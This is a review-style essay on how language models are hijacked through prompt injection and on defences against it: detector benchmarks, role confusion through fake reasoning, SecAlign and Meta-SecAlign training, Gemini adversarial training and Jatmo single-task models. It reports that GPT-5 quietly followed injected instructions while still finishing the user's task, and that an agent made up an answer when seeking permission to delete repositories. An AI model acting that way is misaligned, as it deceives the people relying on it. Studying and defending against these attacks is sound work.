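| Disguised harmful requests | GPT-5.2 | General-purpose | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| Prompt injections | PIGuard | Specialised | 92.1% | 0.3% |
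| Prompt injections | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.6% | 14.4% |

The best general-purpose and specialised detectors were about equally good at catching openly harmful requests, but the specialised ones were faster. By contrast, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), an earlier study from the same project, found that prompted frontier models outperformed every specialised detector.

General-purpose models did better when harmful requests were disguised, for example with role-playing scenarios or unusual encodings. Their median false-alarm rate was 14.2%, compared with 50.4% for the specialised detectors. Waibl and colleagues think many specialised detectors react to the form of an attack instead of its intent, and so flag harmless requests in the same disguises. Whether that counts as an error depends on how the detector is used. A bank whose customers have no reason to send encoded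 messages might accept blocking all of them.

The specialists caught more prompt injections than the general-purpose models, none of which caught more than 69.2%. But the general-purpose models were prompted to look for harmful content, and prompting them to look for injections might have narrowed the gap.

Waibl and colleagues tested all the detectors on the same texts and left out attacks that adapt to their target. *BELLS-O* therefore measures how well detectors handle known disguises, and the ranking could change against an attacker who can try again after each failure. Even without such attacks, most detectors failed to catch requests drawn in ASCII art. The median detection rate was 43.1% for specialised detectors and 10.1% for general-purpose ones, and the two detectors that did catch these requests also flagged most harmless ASCII-art requests.

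### Giving the classifier an order

An attacker can also try prompt injection, leaving the message unchanged and adding an instruction to label it safe. A prompted model might follow the instruction, but a fine-tuned BERT can't, because its last layer only calculates a score for each label. The added words may still raise or lower those scores.

Models differ greatly in how often they follow commands added to the text they are classifying. In Sultana and colleagues' tests, these commands worked between 38% and 100% of the time on Llama-3-70B but at most 6% of the time on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to prioritize the developer's instructions. Added commands seem to have made Claude Sonnet 4 better at detecting phishing. Hasan and colleagues found that it missed 12.7% of reworded phishing emails, but only 2.9% when they added commands to the same emails.

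Commands are also easier to spot than rewording. When Sultana and colleagues asked the two language models to look for manipulated text, the models found every successful command but missed at least 92% of the adaptive rewordings. A developer who prompts a model to filter spam has to test against both, because an attacker will use whichever works. For a classifier that only outputs scores, testing against rewording covers most of the risk. Llama Guard is a language model fine-tuned to write "safe" or "unsafe", so it could still have some of the general-purpose model's tendency to obey commands.

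## Does following instructions make a model easier to hijack?

Prompt injection exploits a model's ability to carry out written requests, so models that follow instructions better should be easier to hijack. Recent tests only partly support this, because developers now train their models to resist such attacks.

### One stream of text

The online shop's general-purpose model receives the developer's instruction and the reviews as one text, split into tokens (words or parts of words). It uses all the tokens to calculate a probability for each possible next token. Instruction tuning has taught the model that a response usually follows a request. A request therefore makes a response to it more likely, whether it comes from the developer or from a review.

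*Defending against prompt injection with structured queries (StruQ) and preference optimization (SecAlign)* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2025) attributes prompt injection to two causes: nothing in the input separates the developer's instruction from the data, and training makes models follow instructions wherever they appear. A developer can remove the second cause by using a model that never learned to follow requests, as Piet and colleagues did with Jatmo, but such a model is not general-purpose.

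Databases once had a similar problem. Sandoval, Fenchenko and Chen (2025), in *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense*, compare a prompt to a database command with a gap for a username. If a program pastes whatever a visitor types into that gap, the visitor can type part of a command instead of a name, and the database will run it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder and the database works out what the command does before filling in the name. The database then treats whatever the visitor typed only as a name to look up.

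Language models have no equivalent of this fix. A database command has a fixed grammar, so software can tell exactly which characters are commands, whereas a request in ordinary language can take endless forms. A database can look up a name without interpreting it, but a model has to interpret the reviews to summarise them, so it can't finish interpreting text before the untrusted part arrives.

### How a model tells who is speaking

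Developers label the source of each piece of text with special tokens, which divide the input into roles such as the developer's system message, the user's message, the model's own reasoning and the output of a tool like web search. In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy based on these roles. The model should put system messages ahead of user messages and treat tool outputs as information rather than instructions. A well-written program stops outsiders from inserting genuine role markers, but the markers are still tokens in the same input as everything else, and the model has to learn what they mean.

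In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well models learn this. They wrapped the same passages of web text in the markers for five roles, then trained a simple classifier to identify the role from a model's internal activations. Since the passages were the same for every role, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers.

Ye and colleagues then applied the classifier to a conversation about gardening with a small open model from OpenAI. For the parts where the model reasoned to itself, the classifier gave an average probability of 85% that the text was reasoning. The average was 83% when they removed all the markers, and 85% when they labelled the whole conversation as the user's words. The style of the text determined how the model represented it, and the markers made almost no difference.

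To show that this confusion can lead to hijacking, Ye and colleagues added fake reasoning, written in the target model's style, to harmful requests. Six OpenAI models complied with at most 4% of the requests without the fake reasoning, and with about 60% on average when it was added. Absurd arguments, such as that the request was acceptable because of the colour of the user's shirt, worked almost as often as plausible ones. Rewording the fake reasoning to remove the model's style, while keeping the argument, cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

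Ordinary prompt injections showed a similar pattern. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that uses tools) leak private data, the success rate was 2% when the classifier detected the least confusion about roles and 70% when it detected the most. This is only a correlation, so the rewording experiment is better evidence that style causes the problem. That experiment also suggests that the instruction hierarchy is hard to enforce because an attacker can imitate the style even though the developer controls the markers.

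### Evidence that better instruction-followers are easier to hijack

An injected instruction can work only if the model is able to follow instructions. Sandoval and colleagues showed this in 2022 with models that are now obsolete. Their main attack was meant to make a model print a phrase the attacker chose. It worked about 8% of the time on GPT-2, which usually wrote something related to the injected request without carrying it out. It worked between 18% and 31% of the time on four sizes of GPT-3.

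Sandoval and colleagues also concluded that larger models are more vulnerable, but their figures for GPT-3 don't support this. Their tables give a hijacking rate of 24% for Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, and 26% for Ada, the smallest, although they say Davinci appeared four times as vulnerable. Size therefore made little difference once a model could follow instructions at all. The highest rate, 46%, was for OPT, a base model from Meta. The scoring compared the output with the attacker's text character by character, so a model that only repeated the attack may have counted as hijacked.

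A comparison of newer models gives the claim better support. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) tested three instruction-tuned Llama models without added defences. The most capable, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, had the highest attack success rate on every benchmark. All three came from Meta and probably had similar training, which removes some of the differences that make models from different companies hard to compare. But three models is a very small sample, and Chen and colleagues had to assume that the training was similar.

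A weak model seems secure partly because it often fails at the attacker's tasks as well as the user's. Chen and colleagues also tested two Qwen models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks in which some tool outputs contain injections. The smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, completed 43% of the ordinary tasks and 3.4% of the injected ones. A newer model with 27 billion parameters completed 90% and 27%, respectively.

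Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind saw something similar when they attacked successive versions of Gemini from early 2024 onwards (*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*). The models became much more capable over that time but not correspondingly harder to hijack, and some that followed instructions better were easier to attack.

### No clear trend across newer models

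*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of the claim, a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. The attackers hid instructions in material such as emails, web pages and code. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model took a specified harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

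Dziemian and colleagues compared these rates with the models' scores on a test of difficult science questions. The correlation was −0.31, so the more capable models were, if anything, slightly harder to hijack. But the p-value was 0.3, meaning that a correlation at least this strong would appear about 30% of the time if there were no real relationship. With only 13 models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.55 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level. The results therefore rule out a very strong link between capability and vulnerability, but not a moderate one.

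In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar correlation of −0.28 between attack success and scores on a general-knowledge exam. They gave 19 models 40 long computing tasks, such as fixing software, and hid instructions in files, terminal output and other material the models would read. On average, 19.6% of the attacks succeeded. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, two of the strongest models, are missing from the accompanying plot, so the correlation may not include them.

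Attacks on GPT-5, a capable model, succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 13% for the newer GPT-5.4 and 8% for the much smaller GPT-5 Nano. GPT-5 often treated the injected instructions as a necessary part of the job. It still completed the user's task in 94% of the attacked runs, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

Models that did poorly on ordinary tasks were not reliably safer from attack in these tests. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters completed only 17.5% of the ordinary tasks, yet 30% of the attacks on it succeeded. Attackers often needed the model to run just one command, which is much easier than completing a long software task.

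Some of the scores are misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest success rate, 3.2%, because a spending limit cut many of its runs short. Results also depend on the software a model runs in. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded against several models and repeated them in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two commercial coding tools, and only 22% worked again. So a ranking of models from one test may not hold in another.

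### What safety training hides

Developers now train their models specifically to resist injections, and the companies with the most capable models may also do the most of this training. A simple model shows how this can hide a real effect of capability. Suppose the attack success rate is

s = aC − bT

plus a constant, where C is a model's capability and T is the amount of training it has had against injections. If T rises by k for each unit of C, then a comparison that ignores training will find that success changes by a − bk for each unit of capability. With a = 1, b = 2 and k = 0.5, the result is zero, even though capability on its own makes hijacking easier. The bias can also hide a benefit. A more capable model might be better at recognising that a request came from an outsider, in which case a would be negative.

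Comparing models from one developer removes some of this bias, but the results conflict. In the competition, Claude Opus 4.5 was harder to hijack than the less capable Sonnet 4.5, which was harder to hijack than Haiku 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models showed a slight opposite trend. In OpenAI's tests, hidden instructions worked 3.77% of the time on the flagship Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. In *INFUSE*, the larger of two Gemma models was harder to hijack, while the larger of two Qwen2.5 models was easier to hijack. Training may still differ within a family, so these comparisons aren't controlled experiments.

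Differences between companies are larger. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability.

Training doesn't seem to remove the shared weakness, however. Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded on one model and tried them on others. Those that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none that had worked on a Qwen model succeeded on Opus. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked on 9 models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios with only small changes. Safety training may therefore block simpler attacks first and leave those that exploit instruction-following more generally.

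### Teaching a model whose instructions count

A developer who wants to keep a model general has to teach it to follow some instructions and ignore others. Sandoval and colleagues tried this in 2022 by putting tags around the user's text and fine-tuning three GPT-3 models to treat the tagged text as data. This cut the success rate of their main attack from 18–31% to zero, though they tested only a fixed set of simple attacks.

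StruQ, short for structured queries, develops the same idea. The developer reserves special tokens to mark where the instruction ends and the data begins, and a filter removes those tokens from untrusted data. Training examples include simulated injections in the data, each paired with a response that answers only the developer's instruction.

SecAlign also trains on simulated injections, but gives the model two responses to compare. One answers the developer's instruction and the other answers the injected one. Let x be the input, y₊ the desired response and y₋ the undesired one. Training reduces

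L = −log σ(β[log(π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x))])

Here π is the probability the model being trained gives to a response, and π₀ is the probability the original model gave it. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant. Before training, the two models are the same, so both logarithms inside the brackets are zero and L is log 2, or about 0.69. L falls as the desired response becomes more likely and the undesired one less likely.

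In the original tests, the most successful attack worked 45% of the time on a model trained with StruQ and 8% of the time on one trained with SecAlign. StruQ lowered a Llama model's score for general usefulness by 4.5%, while SecAlign left it unchanged.

SecAlign turned out to have a much higher cost for larger models that use tools. Chen and colleagues discovered this when they applied it to Llama 3.3 70B, and they developed Meta-SecAlign to correct it. These are some of their results for the same model with each kind of training:

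| Measure | No added defence | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo office tasks completed | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| WASP web tasks completed | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| InjecAgent attacks that succeeded | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% |
| SEP attacks that succeeded | 99.7% | 12.4% | 4.0% |

SecAlign's perfect score against AgentDojo attacks means little, since the model could hardly do anything in that test. SecAlign's training always put the simulated injection at the end of the data, so the model learned the shortcut of ignoring the last instruction it received. In an office task, the last instruction is often the user's own request, and the model sometimes answered it with an empty message.

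Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the simulated injections at the beginning of the data, so the model can't rely on position to identify them. It also trains on the original model's own answers instead of those from an obsolete OpenAI model, so that the model learns to treat injections differently without also changing its writing style. On AgentDojo, the model completed only 15.5% of the tasks when either change was missing.

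Only Llama 3.3 showed the rise from 59.8% to 84.5%, and it had trouble calling tools before the extra training. Three other models lost between 1 and 2 points on the same tasks, while attacks on them succeeded less often. A model can therefore learn to ignore many injected instructions and remain general-purpose. It can also get better at treating commands as data. When Chen and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 to paraphrase a command, it did so correctly 20% of the time before the training and 79% afterwards.

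Commercial models separate instructions from data less completely. In AgentDojo, GPT-5 carried out only 0.2% of the injected tasks and Gemini 3 Pro 2.3%. In SEP, where mostly harmless extra requests are hidden in ordinary text, attacks succeeded 53% of the time on GPT-5 and 75% on Gemini 3 Pro. An attack in SEP counts as successful if any of six versions works, which raises both figures. Still, these models may have learned to recognise harmful or suspicious commands without learning to ignore every command in the data. Ye and colleagues similarly think that current defences rely on remembering known attacks.

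Developers can also explain the rule in the prompt, without further training. Nguyen and colleagues tried this on five models, using tasks and attacks chosen because the undefended models did badly on them. A warning against injected instructions cut the attacks' average success rate from 58% to 14%. Labelling the source of each piece of data cut it by 32.5 points. The warning raised one Gemini model's score on ordinary tasks by 42 points but lowered a Gemma model's by 17.

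All of these defences do much worse against adaptive attacks than against the fixed attacks that produced most of these figures.

### Google's experience with Gemini

Shi and colleagues describe the same kind of training on Gemini, a leading commercial model. In their tests, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or calendar event that contains hidden instructions. An attack succeeds if Gemini sends the attacker private information from earlier in the conversation, such as a passport number. Gemini 2.0 had no defence of its own against these attacks, and a highly successful one cost less than $10 to create.

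For Gemini 2.5, Google used adversarial fine-tuning. Its researchers wrote a wide range of conversations involving tools and used automated attacks to find injections that worked. They then trained the model on responses that completed the user's request and ignored the injection. The email tool appeared in this training but the calendar tool did not, so the calendar results show how well the lesson carried over. These are the success rates of attacks designed separately for each model:

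| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell by 47 percentage points, but the improvement depended heavily on the attack. Beam Search adds strings of random-looking tokens, which Gemini 2.5 almost always resisted. TAP and Actor Critic write injections in ordinary language, and TAP still worked nearly every time on the calendar tool. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater capability probably made the training less effective against these two attacks. This fits the idea that better instruction-following increases the risk, all else being equal.

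Reusing old attacks would have made Gemini 2.5 look much harder to attack. Injections designed for Gemini 2.0 worked on that model 92% of the time but on Gemini 2.5 only 18% of the time.

The training did not noticeably reduce general ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other leading models on a public leaderboard when Google released it. Combining the training with a warning in the prompt worked better than training alone. When the prompt warned the model not to reveal private information, TAP's success rate on the calendar tool fell to 10.8% for Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% for Gemini 2.5. But such a warning could also stop the model from sharing information when the user wants it to. Shi and colleagues regard training as one layer of protection, to be combined with limits on what the surrounding system can do.

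### Current models

Injection attacks succeed much less often against the latest models in their developers' tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside content, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack success rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. GPT-6 Astra also resisted 99.99% of attempts by users to override instructions from the developer or OpenAI.

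OpenAI attributes the improvement to training against GPT-Red, an automated attacker. It developed GPT-Red through self-play, in which models improve by competing with one another (*GPT-Red*, 2026). OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack on the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios copied from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, while people succeeded in 13%.

However, the tests of GPT-6 Astra also use GPT-Red, so the model's scores partly measure its resistance to the kind of attacker it trained against. When OpenAI described GPT-Red in July 2026, GPT-Red had trained less on images and on attacks spread over several messages. GPT-6 Astra may therefore be less resistant to those attacks than its overall score suggests.

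Other companies also report progress. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 resisted injections better than Sonnet 4.6. Dziemian and colleagues retested 2,679 attacks that had already worked on at least one model. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro.

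A persistent attacker can succeed even if each attempt is unlikely to work. Only 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in the competition, but participants eventually found a successful attack in 13 of its 37 scored scenarios.

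## Does training a model for one task stop it being hijacked?

StruQ and SecAlign preserve a model's ability to follow instructions but teach it which ones to follow. Jatmo, which Piet and colleagues used for their review summariser, tries to prevent hijacking by starting from a base model and never training it on instructions.

### How Jatmo trains a specialist

Jatmo has three steps. The developer first collects ordinary inputs for the job, D₁, D₂ and so on. An instruction-tuned model M, called the teacher, then receives the developer's prompt P together with each input and writes an output:

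Rᵢ = M(P + Dᵢ)

Finally, the developer fine-tunes a base model on the pairs of Dᵢ and Rᵢ, leaving out P. The resulting model, F, gives roughly the same output for D alone as the teacher gives for P and D together. An attacker could hijack the teacher, but it only reads inputs the developer trusts. Once the system is in use, only F reads what customers write.

Piet and colleagues used two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-Turbo as the teacher and davinci-002 as the base model. Each of the seven tasks needed at most 400 examples, and the review summariser matched its teacher after ten. A developer with no collection of inputs can generate them with GPT-4. When GPT-4 generated 800 inputs modelled on one real example, the specialised models reached about 96% of the teacher's quality.

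### Almost no successful attacks

For each task, Piet and colleagues tried 13 hostile instructions. They took ten from a public collection, choosing those that worked best on GPT-3.5-Turbo, and wrote the other three themselves. They placed each instruction at the start of the input, at the end and at a random point in between. These are the success rates of the best instruction in each position:

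| Task | Jatmo's quality compared with GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo, start | GPT-3.5-Turbo, middle | GPT-3.5-Turbo, end | Jatmo, worst position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing code | 2% lower | 98% | 12% | 96% | 0% |
| Judging film reviews | 2% lower | 100% | 89% | 99% | 0% |
| Summarising product reviews | Same | 98% | 93% | 100% | 2% |
| Translating English to French | 1% lower | 100% | 52% | 100% | 0% |
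| Summarising news | Same | 99% | 71% | 100% | 1% |
| Detecting toxic comments | Same | 89% | 84% | 85% | 0% |
| Rating sentence similarity | 1% lower | 99% | – | 100% | 0% |

On average, the best attacks worked 87% of the time on GPT-3.5-Turbo and less than 0.5% of the time on the specialised models. This experiment is the most direct test of whether a single-task model is harder to hijack.

However, an attack counted as successful only if the model printed "HACKED" and nothing else. Piet and colleagues checked how many partial successes this strict rule missed by reading the news summariser's responses to 3,900 attacked inputs. They found four: two in which the model printed "HACKED" and then summarised the article, and two in which it wrote nonsense that included the word. A looser rule would have changed the results little, at least for that task.

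The rule also excludes attacks that only spoil the output. Piet and colleagues reason that an attacker who controls the whole input could do that anyway by deleting it. This reasoning fits the online shop poorly, because a competitor who posts one review controls only that review and might be satisfied with a garbled summary of all of them. Someone attacking a toxicity detector would want it to print "No", not "HACKED". Jatmo isn't designed to stop adversarial examples, so the rewordings that fool other fine-tuned classifiers might also fool a detector built with Jatmo.

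It also isn't designed to stop jailbreaks. It needs a separate model for every prompt, which makes it impractical for a chatbot, where people use most prompts only once.

More seriously, ten of the 13 instructions were chosen because they worked against GPT-3.5-Turbo. AdvGLUE has the opposite bias, since its attacks were made for specialised models. Attacks developed against the Jatmo models might have worked more often.

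### A retest with stronger attacks

Suri and McCrae (2025), in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, tried a wider range of attacks on models trained in the same way. They grouped beauty product reviews in threes, had GPT-3.5 summarize each group, and used LoRA to fine-tune three base models on 1,500 examples. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is already instruction-tuned, on the same data.

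Suri and McCrae generated their attacks with HouYi, a program that joins a normal input, a separator such as a line break, and a hostile instruction. It then mutates and recombines the most successful attacks over several generations. They replaced its automatic rewording with variants they had prepared using ChatGPT, so their version was probably less adaptive than the original.

One type of attack told the model to add "pwned" to the end of its output, and the other told it to reveal the current date. With 72 prompts of each type, the results were:

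| Model | Starting point | Overlap with reference summaries (ROUGE-L) | "Pwned" attacks | Date attacks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Base | 0.29 | 13.80% | 5.55% | 9.68% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Base | 0.33 | 16.66% | 5.55% | 11.11% |
| Qwen1.5, 4 billion parameters | Base | 0.43 | 26.38% | 23.61% | 25.00% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Instruction-tuned | 0.88 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

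These rates aren't directly comparable with Jatmo's. The retest used a looser definition of success, which included a good summary followed by "pwned" and any response to a date attack that contained something resembling a date. But its rates are averages over all the prompts, whereas Piet and colleagues reported only the rate for the most successful prompt. An average of 10% could include a prompt that works nearly every time, and an attacker who found it would have no reason to use the others.

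GPT-3.5-Turbo, in the last row, had the same narrow training as the other three models, but every attack on it still worked, as Piet and colleagues had expected of an instruction-tuned model. The starting model therefore seems to matter more than the fine-tuning. A developer who fine-tunes a chat model for one task may end up with a model that seems specialised on ordinary inputs but still follows an attacker's instructions.

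The result could have other explanations, though. GPT-3.5-Turbo came from a different developer, and Suri and McCrae had to fine-tune it through OpenAI's service. A better experiment would fine-tune the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same Llama or Qwen model on the same reviews. Unlike GPT-3.5-Turbo, current instruction-tuned models have been trained to resist injections, so they might not fail as completely.

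### Are better summarisers easier to hijack?

Suri and McCrae also conclude that the models that write better summaries are easier to hijack. The four models fall in the same order on both measures, but with so few models, this would happen by chance one time in 24 even if quality and vulnerability were unrelated.

The differences between some of the models are also tiny. Attackers hijacked Llama 2 in 16 of 144 attempts and the smallest Qwen model in 14 of 144, so the two models would have tied if two more attacks on Llama 2 had failed. Most of the pattern among the three base models comes from the larger Qwen model.

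GPT-3.5-Turbo's quality score is unreliable for a different reason. The score, ROUGE-L, measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary. GPT-3.5 generated the references, so a fine-tuned version of it would probably score well even if its summaries were no more useful than the other models' summaries. Without GPT-3.5-Turbo, only three models remain, and two rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six.

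Jatmo's results are also evidence against a general trade-off. Its specialised models came within 2% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's quality and resisted nearly every attack. GPT-3.5-Turbo graded the four writing tasks, which may have favoured models trained on its outputs. But the three classification tasks, which had independent correct answers, showed the same pattern.

A narrower, more plausible claim is that a base model becomes easier to hijack once it is capable enough to recognise a request. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. They tested mostly base models. On a prompt injection task, performance improved with size at first, then declined.

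Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern when they asked models to translate questions that began with an order to answer them instead. Among four sizes of GPT-3 translating from English into German or French, resistance to this order peaked at one of the middle sizes and then fell sharply. Larger versions of the base model Llama 2 also did worse, but showing the model one example of a correct translation prevented this. Sun and Miceli-Barone judged success by whether the output ended in a question mark, which is a crude test, and all of these models are now obsolete. The results still suggest that greater capability can make a base model more vulnerable and that even slight guidance about the task can offset this.

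### What pretraining leaves behind

Piet and colleagues assumed that a base model can't understand instructions, so a specialised version wouldn't either. But base models learn from web pages where people ask for things and other people provide them. Predicting the next word on a help forum requires some knowledge of what a good answer looks like. Suri and McCrae attribute their specialised models' occasional responses to words like "append" and "rewrite" to this kind of text. Mentions of Python or scripts could also make a model stop summarising and write code.

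In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this knowledge models have before instruction tuning. They gave models an instruction and compared the probabilities of its matching response and a response written for a different instruction. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave the matching response the higher probability 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the instruction-tuned version.

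A base model that can pick the right answer may still not write it, because other continuations are more likely. After a request for a recipe, it might write a list of further requests. Suppose it gives the right answer a probability of 1%, wrong answers 0.2% and everything that isn't an answer the remaining 98.8%. If fine-tuning makes the non-answers a thousand times less likely relative to the answers, the probability of the right answer becomes

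1 / (1 + 0.2 + 0.0988) ≈ 77%

Fine-tuning can make a model follow instructions without teaching it which answer goes with which request. Hewitt and colleagues showed this by training Llama 2 on about 1,000 responses with the instructions removed. In an automatic evaluation, its answers beat those of a normally instruction-tuned version 43% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The base model, without any fine-tuning, won only 2.4% of the time.

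Training on a single task can have a similar effect. Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned two base models on one kind of output at a time, then gave them general requests. These are their win rates against instruction-tuned versions of the same models:

| Single task | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Writing Python code | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Solving maths problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
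| Writing poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Writing recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Writing out chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only to write poems could also explain in prose how US states got their names. Narrow fine-tuning can therefore make a base model better at following instructions in general, but Jatmo relies on the model not following instructions outside its task.

But most of these tasks differ from Jatmo's, where the inputs are material to work on, such as reviews. The inputs for poems and code were themselves requests, such as "Write a poem called" followed by a title, and the maths inputs were questions. The chess inputs were closer to Jatmo's because they were just the two players' ratings, and the chess models responded to almost every request with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened partly because chess games nearly always open with one of a few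 moves, which makes the start of the output very predictable. If so, a model that prints only "positive" or "negative" should be harder to divert than one that writes summaries. Jatmo's failures were all in summarising, but there were too few to confirm this.

Hewitt and colleagues also found that the maths model kept to its trained style when a request resembled its training data but drifted from it otherwise. This may explain the attack that worked on Jatmo's review summariser. The hostile instruction was much longer than the reviews around it, so the input no longer looked much like a set of reviews, and the fine-tuning may have had less influence on the response.

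A model trained for one task could also learn to obey instructions from the chat model that wrote its training data. In *Non-instructional Fine-tuning*, Xie, Syu and Lee (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the first halves of random web texts to complete, then trained base models on the results. The base models learned to follow instructions, even though they had checked that the data contained nothing resembling instruction training. Jatmo also trains base models on text written by a chat model, and nobody has tested whether using outputs written by people would make its models less obedient.

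### Newer base models

The base models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. Hewitt and colleagues point out that developers now often include instructions and responses in pretraining, so a newer base model may in effect have had some instruction tuning. Nobody appears to have repeated Jatmo's full method on a newer base model, but two studies from September 2026 compared recent base models with their instruction-tuned versions.

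Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, attacked four such pairs, with these success rates:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 9.5% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 2.4% | 69.0% |
| InternVL3.5, 1 billion parameters | 14.3% | 90.5% |
| InternVL3.5, 38 billion parameters | 50.0% | 57.1% |

The base version was harder to hijack than the instruction-tuned version in every comparison, by anywhere from 7 to 76 points. But attacks still hijacked the largest base model half the time, so they can succeed without instruction tuning.

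Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives stronger evidence that learning to follow instructions causes the weakness. Models that accept images usually learn to follow instructions from text, and the researchers found them less likely to obey a hostile instruction shown as a picture of the words than one given as text. After they fine-tuned three models on harmless instructions presented as pictures, the success rate of attacks through pictures rose by 13 to 19 percentage points.

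*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result from a different test. The researchers assigned models the role of a customer service agent, then sent messages telling them to abandon it. The base version of Qwen3 4B complied 65% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 28%. A simple classifier could tell the attacks from ordinary questions using either model's first-layer activations, so the base model already represented the difference. The researchers conclude that later training taught the model to resist.

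The difference between the two studies probably comes from what instruction tuning now includes. It makes a model better at carrying out requests, which helps an attacker, but it can also teach the model to stay in its assigned role, which pretraining does little to teach. The attacks in Wen and colleagues' test were also messages from the user, and a base model continuing a conversation may predict that an agent will do what a customer asks.

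Neither study trained its base models for a single task, so the prompt had to describe the job. The models therefore still had one instruction to follow and another to ignore. A Jatmo model's input contains no legitimate instruction, and the model has learned from hundreds of examples to treat all of its input as data. That should make it more resistant than a prompted base model, but the retest suggests that it would still follow some injected instructions. Hewitt and colleagues advise developers to test a model adapted to one task as if they were releasing a general-purpose chatbot.

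## Can a general-purpose model be confined to one job?

Suppose the online shop also wants an assistant that answers customers' questions. Customers can ask about any product in any words, so a specialist built with Jatmo would be impractical. The shop will more likely use a general-purpose chat model and tell it to discuss only the shop's products. Amazon's shopping assistant, for example, is partly built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Scoping means making a general-purpose model answer only requests that belong to its job.

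A general-purpose model given one job keeps its other abilities, and users may find them. In March 2026, developers noticed that the restaurant chain Chipotle's ordering bot, Pepper, could write Python code. According to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, one developer worked out how to reach Pepper from other software, and another connected it to a coding tool as a free substitute for paid AI services. Chipotle quickly changed the bot to prevent this.

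### When is an off-topic answer a security problem?

One lawyer told Gizmodo that using Pepper this way was like taking too many free cheese samples at a supermarket. The main harm is the cost of running the model, as long as only the person who asked sees the answer and the bot can't reach anything private. That cost could grow if many people did it. The coding tool's developer invited others to do the same with other companies' bots.

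Other off-topic answers do more damage. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) mentions a meal planner that made news by suggesting toxic recipes when users entered toxic ingredients. The paper adds that a company may have a legal duty to check how its model behaves, which is very hard if the model will discuss anything.

Someone may also act on the answer. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an agent had to ask a colleague for permission to delete some code repositories. The colleague asked a question that the agent had no information about, and the agent made up the answer "1-2 weeks".

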